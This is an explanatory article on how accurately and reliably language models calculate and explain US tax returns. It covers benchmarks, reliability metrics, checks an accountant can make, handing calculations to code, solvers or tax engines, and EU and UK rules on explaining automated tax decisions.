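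The researchers got much better results by asking each model, in a separate request, only whether the same facts were complete and consistent. The four accurate models then noticed 75% to 83% of the contradictions and wrongly reported one in no more than 5.5% of sound cases. Running the original question three times and looking for disagreement found only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. An accountant who wants a second opinion from a model would therefore do better to ask it to check the facts than to ask for the tax again.

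In this check, the models detected 95% to 97% of conflicts over filing status but only 30% to 59% of those over dependents. Some of the conflicts over dependents may not be real, since a taxpayer can have a child who doesn't legally count as a dependent. The models also flagged something as missing in 80% of the sound cases, so that warning is of little use by itself.

A user can also supply a false rule along with the facts. In *Can you trust AI?*, written for the British consumer organisation Which?, Laughlin asked ChatGPT how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". The limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000, but ChatGPT accepted the higher figure and based its advice on it.

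Mistakes about facts and forms can cost far more than $3. The New York Times gave Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok eight fictional tax situations from a tax-software company's training materials. According to the reprint in The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026), the chatbots got the refund or the amount owed wrong by an average of more than $2,000. They did better when reporters gave the most advanced models the information already sorted by tax document, but most taxpayers don't know which documents they need. About 26% of people were using AI for their 2025 returns, up from 11% a year earlier, according to an Adobe poll cited in CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?*

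### When a model does the grading

Written answers to legal questions are harder for a program to grade than dollar amounts, so Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) uses a language model as the grader. Its 193 test questions are mostly about corporate tax, and an agent researches each one with web search, legal databases and a calculator before writing its answer. Tax professionals wrote an average of 24 checks per question and marked about 40% of them as essential.

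An answer that fails an essential check scores zero. Otherwise it earns a share of the available points, and the benchmark reduces this by up to 30% if the sources it cites don't exist:

score = share of points × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of citations that are real).

In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 77.64%, but it passed every check on only 49.22% of questions. On one public question about state taxes, 12 of the 18 models scored zero, 11 of them because they failed the same essential check.

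Using a judge adds uncertainty that exact comparison doesn't have. If the judge marked each check correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would mark all 24 checks on an answer correctly only about 79% of the time. The share of answers that pass every check is therefore more sensitive to the judge's mistakes than the average score is. The three most accurate models also wrote the longest answers, about 2,400 to 2,800 words, while the experts' reference answers averaged 601. Longer answers may contain more of what the checks require, or the judge may mark them more generously. Human experts would have to mark a sample of the same answers to determine which.

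Results also depend heavily on the type of question. The top score on Vals AI's *TaxEval v2* (2026), an archived set of tax questions, was 80.38%. Hu, Wu and colleagues reported in *TaxReasoning* that the best models fell well short of people on calculations involving tax rules that change, mainly because the models lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to retrieve it. These results provide little evidence about performance in countries with different rules. *TaxPraBen* (2026) covers Chinese tax practice separately with 14 datasets.

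### Getting the same return right every time

A firm that prepares thousands of returns also needs to know whether a model that answers a question correctly once will do so again. NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave inconsistent answers when NerdWallet staff asked them the same tax questions several times.

The usual measure of this is pass^k, the chance of being right in all k attempts. If a model has a 90% chance of answering the taxpayer's question correctly and the attempts are independent, its pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%. When the accountant has a set of runs, she can estimate pass^k directly. With c correct answers in n runs,

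pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C counts combinations, as before. If 18 of her 20 runs gave the correct $2,789, the estimate for k = 5 is 8,568/15,504, or about 55%.

For a benchmark, researchers calculate this for each question and then take the average. Averaging first gives a different result, because some questions are harder than others. The table shows three imaginary models that each answer 80% of ten questions correctly on a single attempt.

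| Chance of a correct answer | Average on one attempt | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten questions | 80% | 33% |
| 100% on five questions, 60% on the other five | 80% | 54% |
| 100% on eight questions, 0% on the other two | 80% | 80% |

The last model is much more useful to a firm than the first, because the firm can find out which two kinds of question not to ask it.

*TaxBench*, published by Rivet, an accounting firm that sells AI-assisted services, tests 16 models on more than 500 prompts, many based on questions from the firm's clients. It reports pass^5, the share of questions a model gets right on all five attempts. The best score on tax knowledge is 84.2% for one attempt and 42.3% for all five. But 0.842⁵ is 0.423, and the other pairs of figures match the same formula to within rounding. Rivet therefore seems to have calculated pass^5 from the average score instead of counting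 how often each model got a question right five times.

That calculation is accurate only if every question is equally hard for the model. If difficulty varies, the true pass^5 is higher, and for this score it could be from 42.3% to 84.2%. Rivet concludes that even the strongest models fail at least once in five attempts on most questions, which may be true but doesn't follow from these numbers. *TaxCalcBench* is better evidence that reliability was a problem in 2025, because its developers ran every return four times and found that pass^k fell as k rose.

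Answers still need checking when they agree. Three different chatbots told one of Rivet's clients that New York doesn't follow a federal tax exemption for certain small-company stock. Rivet says the state does follow it, but the client had already started pricing moving trucks so he could leave New York before selling his shares.

### A procedure for checking a return

The accountant should first get the working into a form she can check. Bock and colleagues asked for each line of the return with its number, the calculation and the amount, which makes it easy to put the model's return next to the official one. She can then go through it in this order:

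1. **Facts.** Compare the wages, filing status, dependents and other facts with the taxpayer's documents, and look for anything missing or contradictory. If the single taxpayer with wages of $39,799 in fact qualifies as head of household, her tax falls from $2,789 to $1,814.
2. **Rule and year.** Find the rule for each line in the official instructions for that tax year. A head of household with a taxable income of $25,300 owes $2,708 for 2024, but $2,699 in the draft of the IRS's *2025 Tax Table*. Both look equally plausible in a model's answer.
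3. **Table or formula.** Check whether the instructions require a table, a worksheet or a percentage, and find the correct row. In one of Rivet's examples, a parent with an income of $28,050 spends $15,000 on care for one child. Many models correctly limit the expenses to $3,000 but then apply the 20% rate for people with higher incomes, which gives a credit of $600. The table's rate for this parent is 28%, so the credit is $840.
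4. **Sums.** Recalculate every line from its inputs with a calculator or spreadsheet, including the rounding. Claude Sonnet 4 once wrote that 85% of a taxpayer's social security benefits were taxable and entered $1,690. The benefits were $1,987, and 85% of that is $1,688.95, which rounds to $1,689.
5. **Carried lines.** Follow each total to the next form and make sure that it arrives once, unchanged and on the right line. Finish with the tax already paid and the refund or balance due.

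Each step relies on the ones before it. Recalculating the tax on $25,199 is pointless if the taxpayer's filing status is wrong, because her standard deduction will be wrong too. When the accountant corrects a line, she also has to redo every later line that depends on it. Her record should include the official page or table she used.

She can do all of this as easily for Claude Opus 5.5 as for gpt-oss. Sums are the easiest part to check with ordinary software, but a calculator check would also have passed $2,789 for the head of household, because it wasn't set up to use the Tax Table.

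## Giving the calculation to code or a tax engine

A few lines of ordinary software can look the tax up in the official table, a step the calculator check left out. A language model can hand work to software by writing a program that calculates the return, translating the facts and the law into formal logic for a solver (software that derives answers from stated rules), or filling in the inputs of an existing tax engine.

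| Design | What repeats exactly | What still rests on the model's judgement | What an auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a program | Every run of the saved program on the same inputs | The facts, the choice of rules and the code itself | Code, inputs and log |
| The model translates for a solver | The solver's deduction from the saved facts and rules | The translation of the facts, and of the law unless people wrote the rules | Facts, rules and the chain of deductions |
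| The model fills in an engine's inputs | The whole calculation | The value of each input | Inputs, engine version and finished return; the code only if the developer publishes it |

When a program calculates the tax, the auditor can be certain that the written steps produced the answer, which she would have to test with a chain of thought. She can also change a line and see how the tax changes. It matters less whether the model was closed, because a program that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote before its retirement still runs, and an accountant can read it as easily as one from gpt-oss. The auditor must save the program, though, because the model may write a different one next time unless she can run the model in a deterministic mode.

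### A table lookup with the wrong filing status

The function below takes a taxable income, a filing status and a saved copy of the 2024 Tax Table. It prints a line for the log and returns the tax.

```python
def tax_from_table(income, status, table):
    for low, high, amounts in table:
        if low <= income < high:
            tax = amounts[status]
            print(income, status, low, high, tax)
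            return tax
    raise ValueError("Income is outside the table")
```

For the earlier head of household, with an income of $47,900 and a taxable income of $26,000, the log entry is `26000 head_of_household 26000 26050 2792`. Anyone who runs the function with the same inputs and table will get $2,792.

Suppose the model misreads her documents and enters "single" as her filing status. The function accepts the value because the table has a column for single taxpayers. The result depends on where the mistake enters the calculation.

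| | Correct status | "Single" in the lookup only | "Single" from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deduction | $21,900 | $21,900 | $14,600 |
| Taxable income | $26,000 | $26,000 | $33,300 |
| Tax | $2,792 | $2,891 | $3,767 |

Another line of code could catch the mistake in the middle column, since a single taxpayer doesn't get a $21,900 deduction. In the last column the numbers are all consistent, so the program reports no error and the taxpayer pays $975 too much. But the log contains the word "single", so an accountant who compares it with the taxpayer's documents can find the mistake without checking any sums.

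### Programs that the model writes

In micro1's April 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one Python script for a whole tax return. micro1 reports that this gave highly consistent results but left the model unable to correct errors as it went. GPT-5.4 worked in small steps, running about 16 commands per return. It scored higher on single runs, but its results varied more. micro1 is a vendor, the three models it tested differ in many other ways, and it gives no figure for consistency.

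In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of code more directly. They had models turn the official instructions for 26 tax forms into a reusable program, with one function for each calculated cell. The models could correct the program using sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, before the researchers froze it and tested it on returns from *TaxCalcBench*. The table gives the share of 2025 returns with every cell correct.

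| Model | No program | No program, web search | Program, first version | Program, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | not reported | 62.5% | 95% |

The last column shows an existing method, in which the model sees how the program failed and revises it freely. Han and colleagues propose a method that finds the cells that disagree with the sample return and rewrites only those. Their method worked far better than free revision for the older GPT-5.5 (95% against 37.5%), but worse for both Claude models and Kimi K3.

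Corrected programs clearly did better than models working alone, though the size of the gap is uncertain. The paper describes 51 test returns, but its percentages fit 50 returns for the models alone and 40 for the programs, so the two may not have been tested on the same returns. Writing code was not enough by itself, since Claude Opus 5.5's first program got fewer returns right than the model did with web search and no program.

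Some of the code is untested despite the perfect score. Programs contain branches, or alternative paths, such as one for married couples who file separately. The test returns covered only about 73% of these branches, and the sample returns used for correction covered only 44%. A taxpayer in an unusual situation might be the first to need a particular branch.

A saved program also repeats its mistakes. GPT-5.5's corrected program for 2024 got 91.4% of cells right but only 35.3% of returns. The main cause was a single incorrect function for the refund line, which made every return with a refund wrong. A model that worked out each return from scratch might have made that mistake only some of the time. But a programmer can remove the error from every return by correcting that one function.

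Testing a program usually requires knowing the correct answer, but perhaps nobody has worked one out for an unusual taxpayer. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) instead uses metamorphic testing, which compares the program's results for similar taxpayers. For example, a blind taxpayer should owe no more than an otherwise identical taxpayer who can see.

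Simple comparisons can miss systematic errors. A program that charged a flat 12% would pass a test that checks whether tax ever falls as income rises. But it would charge $2,400 on a taxable income of $20,000, when the correct tax under the 2024 brackets is $2,168. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues therefore also compare how fast the tax rises at different incomes. The flat program adds $12 for every extra $100 of income, while a correct program adds $10 in the lowest bracket.

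They built a team of software agents that included such tests. Using the small model GPT-4o-mini, the agents had a worst-case pass rate of 45% on complex tasks, compared with 9% to 15% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. These models are now old, but the tests work on any tax program.

### Translating facts and law for a solver

Prolog, a programming language with a long history in legal software, represents knowledge as facts and rules. A model might write the facts that Alice is single and that she earned $39,799 in 2024. Given rules for the deduction and the tax rates, Prolog searches for a chain of rules that determines what Alice owes.

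Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested this on 100 invented cases from a dataset called SARA. The dataset includes nine sections of the US tax code, which its creators edited to make them self-contained and unambiguous. The researchers compared three methods:

- The model reads the statutes and the case and calculates the tax directly.
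- The model translates both the statutes and the case into Prolog.
- People translate the statutes in advance, and the model translates only the case, with five similar cases to imitate.

If Prolog can't run the translation or takes more than ten seconds, the system gives no answer and refers the taxpayer to a professional. A stricter version answers only if two attempts agree.

To compare wrong answers with refusals, they estimated what each case would cost a company that took responsibility for the errors:

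- If the calculated tax is too high, the cost is the amount overpaid.
- If it is too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the true tax, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall.
- A refusal costs $270, the average amount an American spends on filing.
- Any other result costs nothing.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
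| GPT-5, translates statutes and case | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| o3, translates statutes and case | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5, translates case only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, translates case only, two attempts agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1, direct and translated answers agree | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |

When GPT-5 had to translate everything into code, it got fewer cases right than when it answered directly, but it also gave far fewer wrong answers. It did best with rules that people had written. The paper's discussion gives the $15.78 figure for the version that requires two attempts to agree, but its results section gives it for a single attempt.

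The low cost is less impressive than it looks. Five refusals in 100 cases account for $13.50 of the $15.78, so the nine wrong answers add only $2.28. With two attempts there were six wrong answers, and they also add $2.28. The formula ignores every shortfall of $5,000 or less, so if the system told the head of household who owes $2,792 that she owed nothing, that mistake would add nothing to the estimate. The estimate also leaves out translating the statutes by hand. An accountant should pay more attention to the nine cases where the system gave a wrong answer instead of refusing than to the cost estimate.

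Refusal mainly catches translations that don't work as programs. If the model writes that an unmarried taxpayer is married, Prolog will still run and derive the wrong tax. Requiring two attempts to agree can catch an occasional mistake, but not a misunderstanding that the model repeats.

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and human-written rules. Translating the case instead of calculating the tax directly raised GPT-4o's accuracy on tax amounts from 10% to 82% and GPT-5.2's from 73% to 88%, but GPT-5.1's by only one percentage point. On SARA's yes-or-no questions, such as whether a provision applies, every model did better when it answered directly.

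The researchers also found signs that the models had seen SARA during training, so they changed the numbers in the cases and the rules. GPT-5.1's accuracy on tax amounts then fell from 82% to 66% when it calculated directly, but only from 83% to 77% with Prolog. Prolog made little difference to the drop for o4-mini, whose accuracy fell from 85% to 70% with Prolog and by about as much without it.

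### Filling in the inputs of a tax engine

The tests with human-written rules resemble the third design, because the model supplies only the facts. None of these studies connected a model to a commercial tax engine, so they give only a rough idea of how well that would work. A full engine covers many more situations than nine edited sections of law and needs many more inputs.

A tax engine takes the most work off the model. According to Bock and colleagues, whose company sells one, developers have built only about a dozen. The calculations depend on one another so heavily that filing status alone affects thousands of them on Form 1040. If an engine has the correct rules, the model no longer has to supply the Tax Table, the poverty line or the order of the forms from memory.

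The model still has to get every input right, and even a small error rate per input adds up over a whole return. The developer can reduce this risk by copying wages and tax withheld directly from electronic documents, so the model handles only what the taxpayer describes in words.

The developer can also have the engine reject impossible or inconsistent inputs, but someone has to program each check. Some were missing from Direct File, the free filing software that the IRS offered in 2024 and 2025, which used no language model. *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), by the US Treasury's tax inspectorate, TIGTA, identified 41 rules that the software could have checked before submission but didn't. The IRS rejected 3,144 returns from 2,037 taxpayers under those rules. By 20 April 2025, it had corrected the software for seven of them.

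The code of most commercial tax engines is private, so an outside auditor can examine only the inputs and the finished forms. She can enter the same inputs in another company's engine and investigate any lines where the results differ. Matching results don't show that the inputs were right, because both engines used the same ones.

### Law as code that people can read

Direct File gave outsiders more to examine. 404 Media reported that the IRS had published most of Direct File's code on GitHub. The tax rules are in the program's fact graph, which records how each fact about a taxpayer depends on others.

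In *Direct File, fact graph, and a new way of building civic technology*, Thomas, Given and Zucker (2026) draw partly on their experience of building and maintaining the software. They explain the fact graph with a tax credit for low earners. To count for the credit, a child must live with the taxpayer and be under 19, a full-time student under 24, or disabled.

If the child is 17 and the taxpayer hasn't said where the child lives, the graph shows that the software needs to ask about residence but not about school. If the taxpayer then corrects the child's age to 22, school becomes relevant and the software asks about it. Programmers don't have to write a separate instruction for each situation. An auditor can use the same graph to see which facts led to a decision and which ones the software never needed.

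Most accountants aren't comfortable reading XML, the format that holds the rules, so Direct File also has a page showing all its screens. A member of the team explains in alexthemark's *Direct File is open source* that each screen contains wording approved by IRS lawyers and shows which tax tests the question affects. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky studied the code and concluded that it makes the law and the agency's choices clearer even to people who don't read code comfortably, according to University of Illinois College of Law's *Lawsky publishes article on Direct File*. Thomas and colleagues, however, say the tools for non-programmers were still at an early stage when the project ended.

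Statutes often state a general rule and put its exceptions elsewhere. Catala, a programming language from France, lets programmers keep that structure, as Han and colleagues note, so a lawyer can compare each piece of code with the provision it represents. For example, the higher deduction for blind taxpayers can remain a separate exception to the general deduction, whereas an ordinary program might combine the two in one long formula. People still have to write most of this code by hand, which takes time and legal knowledge.

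### Misreadings, new rules and open questions

Readable code can contain a misreading of the law that the people who wrote it didn't notice. Han and colleagues used a separate AI tool to compare 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with human-written versions. The tool proved that 43 were equivalent and, for each of the other seven, found an input on which the two versions gave different results. Claude's version was wrong in six of the seven. In the other, the human-written code used $400,000 as the amount for surviving spouses, but the official instructions set it at $200,000.

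Established tax software has had similar faults. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues mention that OpenTaxSolver misapplied the eligibility rules for the low earners' credit, and that the commercial product TaxSlayer blocked some eligible people from claiming health insurance credits. A model that corrects its code until the results match those of a program such as OpenTaxSolver may therefore copy that program's errors.

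Code for a tax rule can become wrong when the law changes. In 2025, most taxpayers who itemise can deduct up to $40,000 of state and local taxes. That limit falls by 30% of any income above $500,000, but not below $10,000, so someone with an income of $520,000 has a limit of $34,000. Han and colleagues print a function for this rule that is only a few lines long and easy to check against the instructions, but someone has to check it again whenever Congress changes the numbers. Direct File's published rules stop at tax year 2024 because the Treasury suspended the service in October 2025.

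Experts can also miss a mismatch between coded rules and current law. OpenAI used a SARA case to demonstrate that GPT-4 could do taxes. In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) report that the answer, about $10,598, was right under SARA's simplified statutes but wrong under the law in force. SARA leaves out the section that set the rates for 2018 to 2025. A solver using SARA's rules would give the same outdated answer every time, supported by a logically valid derivation.

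Some tax questions have no settled rule to put into code. For example, a freelancer can deduct the cost of a home office only if she uses it exclusively for work. A tax engine can calculate the deduction from a yes or no answer, but it can't determine whether a spare bed in the room makes the answer no. If a language model supplies the answer, it makes that legal judgement, and the engine's log may record only "yes". The accountant also needs the freelancer's own description of the room and the reason for the answer.

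Tests on tax forms and edited statutes mostly avoid this difficulty. Han and colleagues chose forms and instructions partly because they need less interpretation than statutes, and the statutes in SARA were edited to remove ambiguities. Formal translation can help find contradictions in the law, which is the aim of *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), but a court or legislature still has to resolve them.

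Formalising a law can also change who interprets it. *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* (Lawsky, 2024) suggests that if legislators wrote a formal version while drafting a statute, they could take back some of the discretion that agencies and courts now have. It also warns that formal versions of existing law may make it easier to design abusive tax shelters, since software can search formal rules for loopholes as well as errors.

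## Judging whether the explanation is sufficient

An explanation of a tax figure is sufficient if the person who asked for it can act on it. A taxpayer who disputes the figure needs to know which facts and rules produced it to object to one of them. An accountant who signs the return needs grounds for believing the figure is right, and a tax authority or court has to establish whether the law and evidence support it.

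| Reader | Reasons in law | Repeatable calculation | Causal account of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer contesting the figure | Yes, with the facts behind them | Enough to redo the sums | Rarely, unless she suspects that something irrelevant affected the decision |
| Professional signing for it | Yes, for every position on the return | Yes, done independently of the model | No |
| Authority or court reviewing it | Yes | Yes, for the amount; a rerun of the model only if the process is in dispute | Only if the decision's lawfulness depends on what influenced it |

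The head of household who worked out a tax of $2,789 and then received a bill for $2,792 needs to know only that the official instructions require the Tax Table at her income. She can look up the row herself, so it doesn't matter to her whether a person, a tax engine or a language model noticed the $3 difference.

An explanation can give valid legal reasons and still omit an improper influence on the decision. Suppose a tax authority's model questions deductions more often when the taxpayer has a foreign surname. Each letter to a taxpayer could cite a real rule and a real gap in the evidence, so no single letter would reveal the pattern. To detect it, a reviewer would have to change the surname in saved cases and run the model again.

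Courts seldom need to go that far to decide how much tax is owed. The US Tax Court normally works out the tax itself from the evidence at trial and doesn't examine how the IRS arrived at its figure.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right doesn't help a taxpayer who asks a chatbot what she owes, because nobody has made a decision about her. The right could help someone in the EU whose tax authority issued an assessment automatically, though the GDPR lets member states restrict it for tax purposes if doing so is necessary and proportionate.

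*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, is the leading case on what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also showed her a score that indicated very good credit.

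An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list, but held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard by itself. A tax authority therefore couldn't comply by sending a taxpayer the model's weights or a log of its activations. It also couldn't refuse to give an explanation on the ground that the model is too complicated.

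One method the court suggests is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. An authority might write to the single taxpayer with wages of $39,799: "Your tax is $2,789. If you had qualified as head of household, it would have been $1,814." She learns which fact mattered and by how much, and can respond with evidence about her household. Anyone who can rerun the system can produce this kind of explanation, even for a closed model.

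The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness. The court held that the agency had to explain why the score it showed CK differed from the one that led to the refusal. An authority that asked a language model to write reasons after the decision could have a similar problem, because experiments have shown that a plausible explanation may leave out what changed the answer.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that does so must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Under the same judgment, an Austrian law that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret is incompatible with the GDPR.

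This arrangement works less well if the organisation making the decision never had the information. A tax authority that rents a closed model can hand over its prompts and logs, but only the provider has the weights and raw reasoning, and the authority must still explain the decision. The judgment doesn't cover suppliers that refuse to cooperate, so an authority would be wise to test before buying whether it can explain the system's decisions without the weights or raw reasoning.

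The GDPR's rules may still apply even if an official approves each result. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the same court, in its earlier SCHUFA judgment, treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right if a third party "draws strongly" on it. A tax official who almost always accepts the model's figure might be in a similar position to that third party, although SCHUFA concerned private contracts.

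### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, which applies even if the decision wasn't solely automated. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person has this right when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

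The right in Article 86 excludes systems for critical infrastructure and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An AlgoSoc opinion article written shortly before the Act's adoption considers Article 86 useful but points out that it adds little if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice has since confirmed the GDPR right, so Article 86 matters most where a person makes the final decision with a model's help.

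It probably won't apply to most tax decisions, because Annex III doesn't list tax assessment. The nearest entry is law enforcement, and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 59 High-risk AI systems in law enforcement* states that systems specifically intended for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk under that entry. Recitals guide the reading of a law but don't create rules, and the exclusion doesn't cover criminal investigations of tax fraud.

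Some tax-related AI systems could still be high-risk. Annex III, as published on Springlex, includes AI that helps a judicial authority interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. A judge who used a model to help decide a tax appeal could therefore have to give an explanation that the tax office did not have to give. Annex III also covers eligibility for public assistance benefits, which might include a tax credit that works like a benefit. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation, and the final version may help with such borderline cases.

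The starting date is also unclear in practice. The Digital Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), amended the timetable because technical standards and national supervision were running late. The amended *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* (ai-act-law.eu) keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but delays three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III.

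Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk is in one of the delayed sections, and the amended dates don't settle whether someone can invoke Article 86 before that rule applies. The person could argue that the system is already listed in Annex III, and the organisation could reply that no listed system is legally high-risk yet.

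A taxpayer can therefore be covered by neither law. If an official reads a model's output, thinks about it and then refuses her deduction, the GDPR right may not apply because a person decided, and Article 86 may not apply because tax assessment isn't on the list. She would have to rely on the tax authority's ordinary duty to give reasons, which varies by country. In the United States, an IRS notice must describe the basis for the tax it claims, but a poor description doesn't invalidate the notice.

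### Who answers for the return

A person can be responsible for a model's figure without explaining how the model produced it. An American taxpayer signs Form 1040 under penalties of perjury, declaring that she has examined the return and that it is true, correct and complete to the best of her knowledge and belief. A paid preparer also signs a declaration and can be penalized for taking a position without enough legal support. Neither declaration makes an exception for figures that came from software.

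An accountant therefore has to adopt each position as her own. For the single taxpayer, she needs the 2024 standard deduction, the right row of the Tax Table and documents that support the wages. With those, she can defend the tax of $2,789 without mentioning the model.

The accountant's own enquiries matter more when the legal answer depends on the client's circumstances. US tax preparers who claim head of household status for a client must ask enough questions to establish that the client qualifies, and must keep a record of the answers. A saved chain of thought that includes a child and a 60% share of the household costs doesn't show that the accountant asked about either. If the client later turns out to have paid 40%, the accountant will need her notes of what the client told her.

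Responsibility gives the accountant a reason to check and a wronged client someone to pursue, but it doesn't ensure that the check is good. An accountant who signs a hundred model-written returns in an afternoon is as responsible for them as one who recalculates every line, and the signature doesn't show how carefully a return was checked.

### Finding out whether a tax authority used a model

A taxpayer can't ask for an explanation of a model's role if she doesn't know that the authority used one. *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (First-tier Tribunal, 2025) is a British case about finding out whether an authority used a model. Elsbury's business advises companies that claim tax relief for research and development (R&D). Some of these companies had received letters from HMRC, the UK tax authority, with American spellings, em dashes and content that didn't fit the facts of the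 claim. In December 2023 he asked HMRC under freedom of information law how its R&D compliance team used language models.

HMRC answered that it held the information but would not release it, because release could prejudice tax collection. It repeated this after an internal review. Months later it instead refused to confirm or deny that it held anything. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the law, accepted this, reasoning that uncertainty would deter fraudsters.

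The tribunal disagreed and compared HMRC's reversal to forcing a genie back into its bottle. It found no evidence for the claimed risk of fraud and decided the Commissioner had given too little weight to transparency. It gave HMRC 35 working days to say whether it held the information and, if so, either supply it or give reasons for refusing.

The tribunal found that letters to claimants indicated the use of AI, but it relied on unchallenged evidence from Elsbury. The Commissioner didn't attend the hearing, and HMRC was not a party. The tribunal did not examine any individual refusal. Its decision doesn't go as far as Shirley (2025), who writes in *AI in HMRC* that the tribunal revealed that HMRC had been using AI to assess and reject claims.

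HMRC eventually stated that its R&D compliance team did not use generative AI, which was "not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters", according to Scottish Financial News' *HMRC accused of ‘cover-up’ over staff’s unauthorised use of AI*. Sources told the Financial Times that individual caseworkers had used it anyway and that HMRC had disciplined several people. Both accounts could be true if HMRC was describing official policy. A rejected claimant still wouldn't know who or what had written her letter without a record of how it was produced.

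The IRS uses AI more openly, but outsiders still see only part of it. The US Government Accountability Office counted 126 IRS AI projects as of June 2025 (Washington Times, 2026). Of the 49 in operation, 18 were for tax compliance and detecting fraud. About half of the 126 did not appear in public reports, either because the IRS considered them too sensitive or because they were still early tests.

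An explainable system can also go unchecked. In *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), the tax inspectorate TIGTA examined an IRS chatbot for people who owe tax or haven't filed. The chatbot contains no generative AI and gives preprogrammed answers, so a reviewer could trace every reply to text that someone wrote. Yet when the IRS made its live chat with staff permanent in June 2025, it had not assessed whether its chat services were accurate or effective.

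The inspectors followed 206 paths through the chatbot and found that 29 had answers that needed improvement, for example because of broken links. The chatbot failed to recognise or adequately answer 44 of the 53 search terms they tried, and in some cases it displayed programming code. Users could say at the end whether the information had helped, but the IRS neither collected nor read this feedback, even though the chatbot thanked users for it.

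The records for the live chats were unreliable too. One report showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, though the system allowed only three. Staff sometimes chose several codes for how a chat had ended, and sometimes none, so the reports for 2023 and 2024 contained 22,628 more of these codes than chats. An auditor of a language model likewise needs a log of its runs that is accurate as well as complete.

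### Human and machine reasons for one deduction

Lawyers at Debevoise argue that critics hold language models to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer who refuses a mortgage may not know how much her view of the economy influenced her. American credit law requires the lender to give the specific reasons for the refusal, but not a full account of how the officer weighed every factor. The lawyers conclude that, for most uses, a model's decisions can already be explained as well as people expect human decisions to be.

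They distinguish five kinds of explainability. The table applies them to the freelancer with a spare bed in her home office. She has deducted $1,500 for the room, and the tax authority refuses the deduction because she didn't use the room exclusively for work.

| Kind | If an examiner refused it | If a language model refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Process (the steps taken, and by whom) | The case file | The prompt, model version, output and reviewer, if the authority saved them |
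| Design (what the decision-maker is for and how it works) | The examiner's role and training | The provider's documentation |
| Data (the information used) | The documents in the file | The documents in the prompt, but rarely the training text |
| Rationale (the main factors) | The examiner's stated reasons | The stated reasons, if tests confirm them |
| Model (how all the factors combined) | Not available | Not available in a usable form |

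The lawyers are right that nobody can supply the last item for an examiner, and tax deduction law doesn't require it. Their argument about rationale is weaker. They accept that a model's explanation of why it produced an output is almost certainly inaccurate, but in their main example they suppose that a CV-scoring tool could report the two factors that weighed most. They don't explain how the tool would identify those factors.

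Changing the facts can fill this gap, as in the earlier test of filing status. If the model refused the deduction far more often when the case included the bed than when it didn't, the bed influenced the result. No one can repeat this test on a human examiner, who would remember the first version of the case. A model can therefore be easier to study than a person, as long as the authority still has access to the same version of the model.

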